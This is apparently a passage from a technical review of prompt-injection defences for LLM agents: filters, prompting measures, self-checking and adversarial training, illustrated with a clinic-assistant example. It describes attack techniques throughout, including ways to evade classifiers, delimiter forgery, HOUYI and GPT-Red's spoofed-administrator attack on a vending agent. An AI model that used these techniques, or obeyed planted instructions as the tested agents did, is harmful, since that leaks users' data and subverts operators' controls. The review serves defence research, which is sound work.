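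Detection rates also fall on data unlike a filter's training data. Fomin collected 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts and trained probes on the internal activations of four language models. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored an AUC of 0.996 when the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks attacks above harmless text, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time for testing. On one dataset, accuracy dropped from 94.5% to 69.1%.

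The likely reason is that the probes partly learned to recognise the datasets. Some datasets contain only attacks and others only harmless text, so recognising the source is enough to give the right answer. A second classifier could identify the source dataset from the model's activations with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin does not claim that this causes the whole drop, because removing the most suspicious features barely changed the scores. Still, a developer should test a filter on the kind of traffic its agent receives. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) also argues for testing disguised attacks and unfamiliar formats separately, since a single accuracy figure can hide failures on both.

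Small tests can rank filters very differently. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) found that a ProtectAI classifier missed one of 15 injections and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless texts. In Fomin's much larger test, ProtectAI's second version caught 8% of indirect injections. Detection rates can also vary by language. In its developers' own test, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reported detecting 99.9% of injections in Russian and 88% of those in English.

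Newer guard models have less of a problem with false alarms on trigger words, though it persists in some. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of NotInject texts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Llama Guard 4's rate rose from zero to 2.7%.

The delays in the table come from different hardware, and those for GPT-5.5 include network time, so only large differences are meaningful. Delays add up over a long task. If an agent makes 300 tool calls in a turn and the filter checks one text per call, Prompt Guard 2 would add about 13 seconds at the speed Lan and colleagues measured, while GPT-5.5 would add over 19 minutes.

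### Misleading the filter

A guard model that is itself an LLM is also vulnerable to prompt injection. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge this risk for AlignmentCheck, a part of LlamaFirewall in which an LLM judges the agent's actions. They reduce it by withholding tool results from AlignmentCheck and scanning its input with Prompt Guard 2. An input filter can't be shielded from tool results in this way, because its job is to read them.

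The developer's instructions to the guard also have a large effect on what it flags. Fomin tried four prompts for a Llama model acting as a judge, and its detection rate for indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%. With the prompt that gave the highest rate, the model also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in BIPIA.

A small classifier like Prompt Guard 2 only produces a score, so it can't obey an instruction, but an attacker can still change the features the score depends on. If the classifier relies on trigger words, the attacker can avoid them or break them up with extra spaces. Meta tried to counter the extra spaces by changing how Prompt Guard 2 splits text into tokens. Fomin found that some features in the probes responded to email formatting, because one large set of harmless examples consisted of emails from the company Enron. An injection written as a routine business email might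 therefore be less likely to be flagged.

Filters are still useful against common attacks. According to Chennabasappa and colleagues, explicit jailbreaks are easy to detect because they are repetitive and often used by novices and automated tools. They replayed saved AgentDojo runs from ten models and found that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, while the share of tasks completed barely changed, from 47.7% to 47.0%. All the attacks used one well-known template, and the researchers caution that the filter may not be enough against more varied ones. Such a filter is more useful against an attacker who sends the same text to thousands of mailboxes than against one who tests new wording. When Ma and colleagues tested PIGuard with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, it stopped every static attack, but 28% succeeded after they adapted the attacks.

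## Making the model screen its own prompt

The underlying model can also screen its own input without retraining. A developer can prompt the model to treat outside text as untrusted, or add a second call in which a model inspects the text before the agent uses it. Both methods take little code.

### Warnings and repetition

A warning tells the model not to obey text from outside, and repetition reminds it what the user asked for. With both in place, the clinic assistant's software assembles the prompt as follows:

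1. It writes the system prompt and adds a warning that emails and web pages may contain instructions, which the model must not follow.
2. It adds the user's request for an appointment.
3. It adds the text that a tool returned, such as the stranger's email.
4. It repeats the user's request below that text.

Researchers call the repetition a sandwich defence because it places the untrusted content between two copies of the user's instruction (*PISmith*, 2026). Neither measure needs an extra call to the model.

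Early tests of warnings were discouraging. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI models available in 2023 on 1,000 generated documents with planted instructions to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, around 60% of the attacks succeeded, and a warning hardly changed that rate. Adding a few worked examples of how to handle planted instructions brought it below 5%, but Hines and colleagues distrusted that result because the examples closely resembled the test attacks.

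### Marking and encoding untrusted text

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in the same paper, changes how untrusted text looks. Its middle version, datamarking, works like this:

1. The software picks a marker that does not occur in the email.
2. It replaces every space in the email with the marker.
3. It explains in the system prompt that text with this marker comes from outside and that the model must not take instructions from it.
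4. The model reads the marked email and continues with the user's request.

A weaker version, delimiting, puts markers only at the beginning and end of the text. A stronger one, encoding, converts the whole text into a format such as base64, which represents any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The model has to decode the text as it reads.

In the summarisation test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate, datamarking reduced it from about 50% to 3.1%, and base64 reduced it to zero. When the models answered questions about the documents instead, the rate with datamarking was 8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% for GPT-4. Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language benchmarks. Base64 made that model's output considerably worse, while GPT-4 could mostly process the encoded text, so Hines and colleagues recommended encoding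 only for the most capable models. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and the attacks only tried to make the model print a keyword, which is much simpler than getting an agent to send a file.

Hines and colleagues advised against delimiting because an attacker who learns the marker can copy it and appear to end the untrusted passage early. They proposed choosing a new random marker for every call. With five characters drawn from a set of 30, there are 30^5, or 24.3 million, possible markers. They also suggested placing markers at random positions, since markers placed only at spaces would miss an attack written without them. If the software encodes untrusted text with a simple letter substitution, an attacker can scramble an instruction in advance so that the encoding restores it. A secret marker prevents forgery, but it doesn't help if the model obeys an instruction that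 is correctly marked as coming from outside.

Hines and colleagues acknowledged that they did not clearly understand why spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a special token every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. Google's experiments indicated that the insertions help mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction, which makes the model less likely to act on it. If so, datamarking works more by garbling the instruction than by labeling its source. That would explain why delimiters, which leave the words intact, are so much less effective. The protection would also depend on how a language splits into tokens, and the Google researchers expected it to work poorly in some languages.

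### Results with newer models

In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested two of these measures on an agent built on GPT-4.1. They used four well-known attack templates in AgentDojo's 629 scenarios and counted an attack as successful if any of the four worked. Without a defence, the success rate was 54.5%. Delimiters reduced it only to 51.5%, while repeating the user's request reduced it to 29.9%. Under attack, repetition also raised the share of user tasks the agent completed from 64% to 76%.

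In 2026, Ma and colleagues tested warnings and delimiters on five models. The warning was a sentence before every tool result, and the delimiters surrounded each result. The table gives success rates for AgentDojo's standard static attack over 389 pairs of user and malicious tasks.

| Agent's model | No defence | Warning | Delimiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% | 39.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% | 45.0% | 54.5% |
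| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% | 4.9% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.9% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The warning cut the rate by a third for GPT-4o mini and by almost nine-tenths for GPT-5.4 mini. It seems to help most with models that already resist injection fairly well, perhaps because they learned in training to give some sources priority over others. The choice of model mattered more than either measure. Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence did far better than GPT-4o mini with a warning.

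Ma and colleagues call their delimiters spotlighting, but they tested only the version that Hines and colleagues advise against. The table therefore doesn't show how well datamarking or encoding would protect these models. Differences of a few points, such as Gemini's higher rate with delimiters, may be chance, since the experiment doesn't report how much results varied between runs. Delimiters may also interfere with ordinary tasks. With no attack present, DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed 51 of 57 tasks without them and 43 with them, while the warning didn't reduce the number it completed.

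How much a warning helps also depends on what the user asks for. Ma and colleagues sorted the user tasks by how much each request left to outside content. When the request specified the action and its details, the warning reduced the attacks' success rate against GPT-4o mini from 43% to 20%. When the user left the choice of action to a document, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the rate fell only from 88% to 67%, though there were just 24 such cases. The user wants the agent to follow the instructions in the list, and a general warning against doing so doesn't help it distinguish those a colleague wrote from those an attacker added.

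Adaptive attacks are much more effective against these measures. Narisetty and colleagues cite success rates above 95% against both spotlighting and sandwiching.

### Asking a model to inspect the text

A second model call separates the inspection from the task. In the basic version, called self-examination, the software asks a model whether the email contains injected instructions and passes the email on only if the answer is no. The checker can be the agent's own model in a fresh conversation, so the developer doesn't have to train a separate filter.

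Small models are bad at screening their own prompts. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, using a yes-or-no question. Depending on the task, the model flagged between 89% and 100% of clean texts. It missed every attack whose planted task was hate-speech detection, and between 8% and 21% of attacks with other planted tasks.

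Screening a prompt for injected instructions is difficult because harmless text often contains instructions too. A doctor's letter, for example, may tell the patient to book a follow-up within two weeks. The model has to decide whether an instruction is meant for the patient or meant to redirect the assistant.

PromptArmor, the method that Shi and colleagues introduced, asks the checker to find the planted passage so that the software can remove it. The stranger's email would go through these steps:

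1. The mailbox search returns the email. Before adding it to the assistant's prompt, the software sends it to the checker and asks whether it contains an injected prompt.
2. The checker answers yes and copies out the passage about forwarding the insurance document.
3. The software builds a search pattern from the words in that copy. The pattern allows any characters between the words, because models often change spaces and punctuation when they copy text.
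4. The software finds the matching passage in the original email and deletes it.
5. The rest of the email goes into the assistant's prompt, and the assistant carries on with the booking.

Deleting only the passage keeps the rest of the email, which the user may need. But this depends on the checker copying the passage accurately. If it paraphrases, the pattern in step 3 may match nothing, and the software then needs a rule for handling an email that the checker has flagged.

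With GPT-4.1 as both agent and checker, PromptArmor missed 0.13% of contaminated tool results and wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean ones. The attack success rate fell from 54.5% to zero, and the agent completed 72% of user tasks under attack, up from 64%. AgentDojo was public before GPT-4.1 was released, so the model might have seen the test during training. To check, Shi and colleagues gave the model the beginnings of samples to complete, and it closely reproduced the rest in only 3.5% of cases.

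Weaker checkers did worse. Even after Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo missed 15.7% of contaminated results and raised false alarms on 11.2% of clean ones. Without the definition, it missed 60% of contaminated results. They also tested the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 63% of clean results when it answered immediately and missed 76% of contaminated ones when it reasoned first. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors with or without reasoning first.

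PromptArmor needs at least one extra model call for each tool result. Shi and colleagues give no figures for time or price, but a check should usually take less time and money than an ordinary step with the same model, because the checker reads only the new text while the agent's model reads the whole conversation.

### Known-answer detection

Another method avoids asking the checker for an opinion. It gives the checker a trivial job and looks at whether the incoming text disrupts it:

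1. The software generates a secret word, such as a random string of seven letters.
2. It tells the checker to repeat the secret word once and ignore the text that follows, and then adds the email.
3. If the reply contains the secret word, the software treats the email as clean.
4. If the word is missing, the checker has probably followed an instruction in the email, and the software blocks it.

Known-answer detection therefore works best with a checker that easily follows injected instructions. A model that resists them will repeat the secret word, and the injection will go undetected. If the agent's own model is the checker, making it more resistant to injection also makes it worse at detecting it. For this reason, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a separate checker in DataSentinel to be more vulnerable and left the agent's own model unchanged.

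The detection rule flags a text *x* if *k* ∉ *g*(*s* ‖ *x*), meaning that the checker *g* does not output the secret word *k* when given the instruction *s* to repeat *k*, followed by *x*. Training alternates between an attacker and a defender. Both use a loss function ℓ, which is small when a model's output is close to a desired text.

The simulated attacker looks for a contaminated text *x*′ that maximises

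−ℓ(*k*, *g*(*s* ‖ *x*′)) − α·ℓ(*y*, *f*(*t* ‖ *x*′)).

This rewards a text that leaves the checker able to repeat *k* while making the application's model *f*, which is working on the user's task *t*, produce the attacker's desired output *y*. The defender then adjusts the checker to minimise

−ℓ(*k*, *g*(*s* ‖ *x*′)) + β·ℓ(*k*, *g*(*s* ‖ *x*)).

The checker learns to repeat the secret word when the text is clean and to omit it when the text is contaminated. The weights α and β balance the two aims in each formula. Liu and colleagues set both weights to 1 and found that three rounds of training were enough.

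The DataSentinel paper tested its detector on seven language tasks, including spam detection and summarisation, with Mistral-7B as the checker and Llama 3 8B as the application's model. Ordinary known-answer detection wrongly flagged between 1% and 10% of clean texts, depending on the task, and missed up to 21% of optimised attacks. DataSentinel wrongly flagged at most 1% and missed at most 7%. Each check required one extra query, which took about 1.6 seconds, compared with 15.3 seconds for the task itself. Fine-tuning took about three hours on one graphics card.

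DataSentinel did much worse in agents. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues found that it missed 48.8% of contaminated tool results and that 38.6% of attacks still succeeded. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues had tested it on individual language tasks, whereas AgentDojo's attacks come in tool results.

A more basic limitation is that the secret word shows only whether the text took over the checker during a dummy task, and the same text may have a different effect during the real one. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) also reported a handwritten attack that reliably passed known-answer checks and still took over the application's model, without access to the model's internals. Text that contains no instruction poses a similar problem. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, DataSentinel missed 87% of optimised attacks when the user's task and the attacker's task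 were both sentiment analysis. The attacker then only has to change the answer, which misleading data can do. An email that falsely announces a new booking site for the clinic would probably pass too, because it contains no instruction to stop repeating the word.

### When the checker and the agent fail together

The main objection to all these checks is that the checker reads the same hostile text as the model it protects. Text persuasive enough to fool the agent may also fool the checker.

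The share of attacks that get through is the share that work on the agent's model multiplied by the share of those that the check misses. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 different texts. The attack would work on the agent's model with 100 of them, and the check would miss 100 of the full 1,000.

| | Missed among the 100 that fool the agent | Missed among the other 900 | Total missed | Attacks that get through |
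|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10 | 90 | 100 | 1% |
| Correlated failures | 60 | 40 | 100 | 6% |

The check has the same overall miss rate of 10% in both rows, but six times as many attacks succeed in the second. A developer who measures only the overall rate can't tell which row applies. Measuring the miss rate only on attacks that succeed against the unprotected agent is more informative.

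Supporters of self-screening reply that answering a narrow yes-or-no question is easier than the agent's full task. The agent has to read a long conversation, plan several steps and decide which instructions matter. The checker reads one text and has been told to look for an attack. It also needs no tools, so an attacker who takes control of it can only make it give a wrong answer.

Shi and colleagues' results support this reply. As an agent, GPT-4.1 fell for attacks in more than half of the scenarios, but none succeeded when the same model was also used as the checker. The attacks that fooled the agent evidently did not fool the checker. However, all four attack templates were well known and recognisably worded. When they used a program to search for new templates against the defended agent, the success rate was still only 0.34%, but they tried only one automated method. Results on more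 varied text are less impressive, and even GPT-5.5 made many errors as a judge in the eBay test. Mistral-7B and the smallest Qwen3 performed poorly even when asked the narrow question, so the reply holds only for fairly capable models.

The least favourable evidence comes from Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, switched off its built-in safety filters, and had an attacking program send ten messages per round, revising them as it went. A defence that combined fixed patterns with a check by the same model suffered a near-total leak in round 39. A plain warning lasted until round 49, delimiters until round 84, and a sandwich defence that repeated the security rules until round 277.

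This was a harder test for a checker than the clinic case because the attacks came from the user. Users are allowed to give instructions, so the checker could not treat an instruction as suspicious in itself. Deep and several colleagues work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing such defences.

Even so, the measures worked better together than alone. Deep and colleagues combined the fixed patterns, the model's check, the warning, the delimiters, the repeated rules and a ranking of instructions by priority. Of 5,000 attacks on this combination, 23 caused a leak, and none revealed a complete secret. The measures therefore didn't all fail on the same attacks, although all except the fixed patterns relied on the same model.

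## Adversarial training of the underlying model

Adversarial training changes the model's weights, which filters and prompts leave unchanged. The developer trains the model further on attacks so that it learns to carry out the user's request and ignore instructions planted in outside text. This requires the ability to train the model, so a company that builds its clinic assistant on a commercial model depends on the provider's training.

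### The training objective

Researchers first used adversarial training on image classifiers. Adapted to prompt injection, the objective is:

min_θ E [ max_{*a* ∈ *S*} ℓ(θ; *I*, *c* ⊕ *a*, *y*) ]

- θ stands for the model's weights, which training adjusts.
- *I* is the user's request, *c* is the harmless outside text that goes with it, and *y* is the response the model should give. E means the average over many such tasks.
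- *a* is the attacker's text, and *c* ⊕ *a* is the outside text with the attack inserted.
- *S* is the set of injections the attacker may use. It might allow any text of up to 50 tokens in the body of one email, but no changes to the user's request.
- ℓ is the loss, a number that is small when the model's response is close to *y* and large when the model follows the attacker.

For each task, the max is the loss on the injection that makes it highest. The min is over the model's weights, and it is reached by the weights that make the average of these worst-case losses as low as possible. A model with an average near zero would resist almost every attack in *S*, including attacks nobody has tried yet.

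The inner search for the worst injection is the hard part. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 possible injections of 50 tokens. An attack on an image classifier can shift every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the loss, but tokens are discrete, so text can't be adjusted gradually in the same way. Some methods search for effective tokens mathematically, but Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) of OpenAI note in *GPT-Red* that these methods often need access to the model's internals and many queries, and that the attacks they find transfer poorly to other models. Testing one candidate on an agent can mean running a task of many steps. Each change to the weights may also change which injection is worst, so the search has to start again.

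In practice, developers train on the strongest attacks they can find, and the loss on these is at most the maximum loss over all possible attacks. If few attacks succeed by the end of training, the model may have become robust, or the search for attacks may have been weak.

### Instruction hierarchies and separate channels

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy. Each message has a privilege level, with the system prompt at the top and tool results at the bottom. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher privilege. A typical training task puts a rule in the system prompt, such as never to reveal a PIN, and lets an attacker write the user's message. A program can then check whether the PIN appears in the reply.

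A model trained this way can still mistake one level for another, which is the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1 to follow the hierarchy, but Wallace and colleagues found that it resisted only 5.2% of direct injections that imitated its own reasoning.

StruQ, another method from 2024, puts the user's request in one type of message and outside text, such as an email or web page, in another. The developer trains the model by planting instructions in the outside text and rewarding responses that answer only the user's request. The developer uses a few known kinds of injection to approximate a search for the worst case.

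Special markers separate the two channels, so the agent's software has to stop attackers from copying them. Removing exact copies is not enough, because *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that replaces the markers with other tokens that the model represents with similar internal vectors. The model may then treat part of an email as a new message from the user.

### Preference training in SecAlign

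SecAlign, by some of the researchers behind StruQ, also shows the model what not to do. Each training example pairs a good response with a bad one. For the clinic assistant, an example might look like this:

- **Prompt:** The user asks for a summary of an email. The email confirms an appointment on Tuesday at ten, and a planted instruction asks for the user's insurance number.
- **Preferred response (*y*⁺):** The appointment is on Tuesday at ten.
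- **Rejected response (*y*⁻):** The user's insurance number.

SecAlign's successor, Meta-SecAlign (2025), trains on such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises the loss

−log σ(β·Δ), where Δ = log [π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − log [π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)].

Here *x* is the prompt with the injection, π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a whole response, and π₀ is the probability that the original model assigned to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β determines how quickly the loss falls as the two models diverge.

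Before training, the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If β = 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, σ(Δ) rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

The attacks used in training are simple. According to Peng and colleagues, most are plain instructions at the beginning or end of the outside text, and a smaller share imitate the end of one message and the start of another. The formula does not cover attacks that look different, and the model may or may not generalise to them.

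### Token-by-token feedback in SecOPD

Preference training compares whole responses, but a response that summarises the email correctly and then adds the insurance number matches neither the preferred response nor the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with one score per response has a similar problem, because a low score for the leak also penalises the correct summary.

SecOPD, which Peng and colleagues published in August 2026, gives feedback on each token through a technique called on-policy distillation:

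1. The software prepares two copies of a task. The attacked copy contains an injection and the clean copy does not.
2. The model in training, called the student, responds to the attacked copy.
3. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, reads the clean copy. It calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's response.
4. Training makes the tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the student did more probable, and the others less probable.

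The feedback on the token *z*ₜ at position *t* is

*A*ₜ = log π_teacher(*z*ₜ | clean copy, earlier tokens) − log π_student(*z*ₜ | attacked copy, earlier tokens).

If the student gives a word of the summary a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the feedback is +0.18. If the student gives the first digit of the insurance number a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the feedback is −6.7. The teacher gives the digit a low probability because its input doesn't include the injection. This method works only in training, where the developer planted the injection and therefore has a copy of the input without it.

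Peng and colleagues tested SecOPD on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. They trained the model on about 19,000 examples from a public set of instructions, none of which involved tools. For comparison, they also trained the same model with Meta-SecAlign and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that gives each response one score.

| Training | Attack success, PISmith | Attack success, AgentDojo | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo tasks completed under attack |
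|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 26.7% | 92.8% | 74.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 94.0% | 5.5% | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| GRPO | 61.2% | 0.7% | 82.5% | 79.2% |
| SecOPD | 9.0% | 4.7% | 90.7% | 79.8% |

### Why the two tests disagree

PISmith's attacks succeed less than a tenth as often against SecOPD as against Meta-SecAlign. On AgentDojo, the two defenses perform almost equally, with attacks succeeding in 45 of 949 scenarios (4.7%) against SecOPD and 52 (5.5%) against Meta-SecAlign.

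The main reason is that only PISmith adapts its attack to the defence. It uses reinforcement learning on 100 practice examples to train a separate attacker model against each defence. The attacker writes ten injections for each of 1,024 test tasks, and the attack succeeds if any of the ten works. The AgentDojo test uses one saved template for every scenario. Meta-SecAlign usually resists that template, so the test barely distinguishes Meta-SecAlign from SecOPD. When PISmith's attacker is trained against Meta-SecAlign, it finds wording that works almost every time.

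The two tests also measure different kinds of harm. An attack in the PISmith test succeeds if it gets an extra answer or sentence into the model's text, while one in AgentDojo succeeds only if the model completes a malicious task through tool calls. Peng and colleagues also repeated the user's request in the prompt for every model on AgentDojo, so even the "undefended" model had a sandwich defence. Only 26.7% of attacks on it succeeded, which left less room for training to show an improvement.

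The PISmith result is better evidence about a determined attacker, but it covers only text tasks similar to those in SecOPD's training. Peng and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack on tool use. SecOPD's AgentDojo results also vary widely around their average. The attack succeeded in 0.5% of office workspace scenarios but in 24.8% of those set in the messaging service Slack.

Even so, the experiment gives more reason than the 2024 study of nine models to hope that a model can learn to separate instructions from data. In one test, the user asked the model to answer a question in the outside text, which also contained an instruction to add an unrelated sentence. The Meta-SecAlign, GRPO and SecOPD models all answered the question, but only the SecOPD model left the sentence out. It had therefore not simply learned to ignore every request in outside text.

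The separation is still statistical, and 9% of attacks succeeded within ten attempts. The separation also depends on software that labels outside text correctly. Peng and colleagues exclude agents that must infer from context which parts of a prompt to trust. If the user pastes a stranger's email into a request to the clinic assistant, the software labels the email as trusted.

### Training against attacks that change

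SecOPD, like SecAlign, draws its training attacks from a fixed collection. Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *COPA*, add new types of attack one after another, which risks making the model forget how to resist the earlier ones. COPA therefore stores 60 examples and repeats them during training. It chooses most often the examples with the smallest margin,

*m* = log π(safe response) − log π(unsafe response),

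because these are the attacks the model handles worst.

Sood and colleagues reported that COPA kept the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B below 6% in all three of their test scenarios. In the hardest, which used mathematically optimised attacks, the rate was 25% with SecAlign and 74% with no defence. However, the training attacks came in a fixed order from nine categories of an existing benchmark, and no attacker adapted them as COPA improved.

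Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) argue in *CODEL* that training on fixed attacks teaches a model to recognise how injections usually look. They rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand, keeping the attacker's goal, the target tool and the position of the injected text. The new versions presented the malicious step as part of a plausible workflow, with several normal steps before it. Three of the original attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, compared with ten of the rewritten ones. Against PIGuard, the input filter, the number of successful attacks rose from seven to sixteen.

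CoDeL, their method, trains a defender against an attacker that keeps searching for new weaknesses. The attacker organises its search as a tree. Each path specifies the step at which the agent reads the injection, the method of attack and the exact text. To choose the next branch, the software calculates

(successes / visits) × average delay + *C*·√(ln *N* / *n*).

The delay is the time between the agent reading the injection and first acting on it, scaled to between 0 and 1. *N* is the number of visits to the parent branch, and *n* is the number to the current branch. The constant *C* sets how strongly the search is weighted toward rarely visited branches. The search is therefore biased toward attacks that succeed and take effect late.

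The defender then trains on the attacks that worked, mixed with harmless tasks. It gains 2 points for refusing an attack and loses 8 for carrying it out. It also gains 1.2 points for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting a step. A defender that refuses the attack but also abandons the user's task therefore scores a total of −0.5, while one that refuses and continues the task scores 3.2.

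Yang and colleagues also ran the training with one side frozen. When both sides learned, the attack success rate fell from 29% to 3% over ten rounds. When the attacker was limited to AgentDojo's original attacks, the rate fell to under 5% within three rounds and eventually to zero. But the zero reflected a weak search for attacks. In the final AgentDojo test, 9.7% of attacks succeeded against the defender trained on fixed attacks, compared with 4.2% against the one trained against a changing attacker. When only the attacker learned, the success rate rose from 27% to 66%.

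AutoDojo's adaptive attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time against CoDeL and 18.9% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. CoDeL had an advantage in this comparison because its defender was trained on AgentDojo, and AutoDojo uses the same environment. The main experiments used models of only seven and eight billion parameters.

When both the attacker and the defender are trained, the attacker must succeed at least occasionally, or it has no successes to learn from. *CoER* (2026), which uses Qwen3.5-9B for both, therefore first trains the attacker to imitate 3,995 successful attack conversations generated by other models.

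### GPT-Red

OpenAI applied the same idea on a much larger scale. GPT-Red is an attacker model that Wallace and colleagues trained from GPT-5.5, using roughly as much computing power as OpenAI spends on the reinforcement learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. They call the method self-play because attacker and defenders learn by competing:

1. The software chooses a task, such as a web search or a coding job, and a defender model to carry it out.
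2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in a tool result, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the outcome and revises the attack.
4. GPT-Red submits a final version. It earns nothing if automatic checks find that the attack broke the rules, for example by changing text that a real attacker could not reach.
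5. The software inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting it and completing the task. Reinforcement learning then updates both.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so Wallace and colleagues used many defenders with different weaknesses. In a smaller experiment, they compared self-play with training against an attacker that did not learn. Self-play produced more robust defenders and did so faster.

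OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, *GPT‑Red*, reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from an earlier public competition, compared with 13% for human testers. Part of this gap probably comes from GPT-Red's ability to test its attacks on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote attacks without testing them, and much better when it could query the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may invent scenarios or kinds of attack that it does not consider.

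GPT-Red also attacked a deployed agent, built by Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then sent its attack to the real agent, with false metadata that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50, getting the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI said that it had disclosed the weaknesses and that new safeguards were being tested.

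A third test used ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on, in which it tried to steal data from a Codex agent running GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier scenarios but stalled on the harder ones, while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. This suggests that self-play taught GPT-Red skills it could use outside its training tasks.

### How well GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red

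OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. It resists 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

These figures come from the developer, and the 0.05% test used GPT-Red, the attacker whose attacks GPT-5.6 was trained on. The 0.05% is therefore not a general failure rate, and a more capable attacker would probably succeed more often, as in Kurakin and colleagues' tests. It also covers only direct injections, not indirect ones such as the stranger's email.

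Results on indirect injection vary more. In the scenarios from the public competition, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. When Wallace and colleagues replayed human-written attacks saved from the competition, none worked, although these attacks were static. They also kept some of the hardest material out of training, including the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red attacks, several datasets and all agentic coding tasks. On these sets, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Grading errors and ambiguous tasks account for some of the failures, but the results are still far from 0.05%. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

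### The older claim about HOUYI

Ben Hassouna and colleagues suggest adversarial training in their framework as a way for a model to protect itself, but they also call it vulnerable to an attack named HOUYI. *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) introduced HOUYI to attack commercial applications without access to their prompts or models. HOUYI infers what an application does from its replies, writes text that appears to end the application's own instructions, and revises that text according to the response. It worked on 31 of 36 applications, while older techniques had partly succeeded on two of ten in a pilot study.

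This is strong evidence that applications in 2023 were easy to attack, but not that adversarial training is weak. Liu and colleagues treated the applications as black boxes, so their results can't show how each underlying model was trained or what difference the training made. They also tested "common defensive mechanisms" on open-source projects, but their summary of the experiments mentions no adversarially trained model. Supporting the claim would require attacking the same model with and without adversarial training.

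The other source that Ben Hassouna and colleagues cite on adversarial training is a 2015 paper on adversarial examples, written when this research dealt mainly with image classifiers. Their conclusion that training alone is not enough has stronger support in later work than in the evidence they cite. PISmith's 94.0% success rate against Meta-SecAlign comes from the kind of comparison that the HOUYI study lacks. That comparison also shows that the weakness depends on the training method, since SecOPD did much better on the same model. Ben Hassouna and colleagues also object that good adversarial examples are hard to select, which is a difficulty of the inner search.

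### Lost ability, refusals and unfamiliar attacks

Training a model to resist injection can make it worse at ordinary tasks. Across seven benchmarks, Peng and colleagues found that GRPO lowered the average score from 88.1% to 83.1%, while SecOPD left it unchanged. However, the SecOPD model failed 46 mathematics problems that the original model had solved. Only four of these failures involved faulty reasoning. In 20 others, the model switched to an unrelated problem at the end or garbled its final answer.

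Smaller models may lose more of their ability to complete tasks. When Yang and colleagues applied SecOPD to Qwen2.5-7B, the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed when not under attack fell from 63% to 27%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share fell from 73% to 10%. The cause could be model size or the way Yang and colleagues set up the training, because they were testing a competitor to their own method and neither model is the one that Peng and colleagues used.

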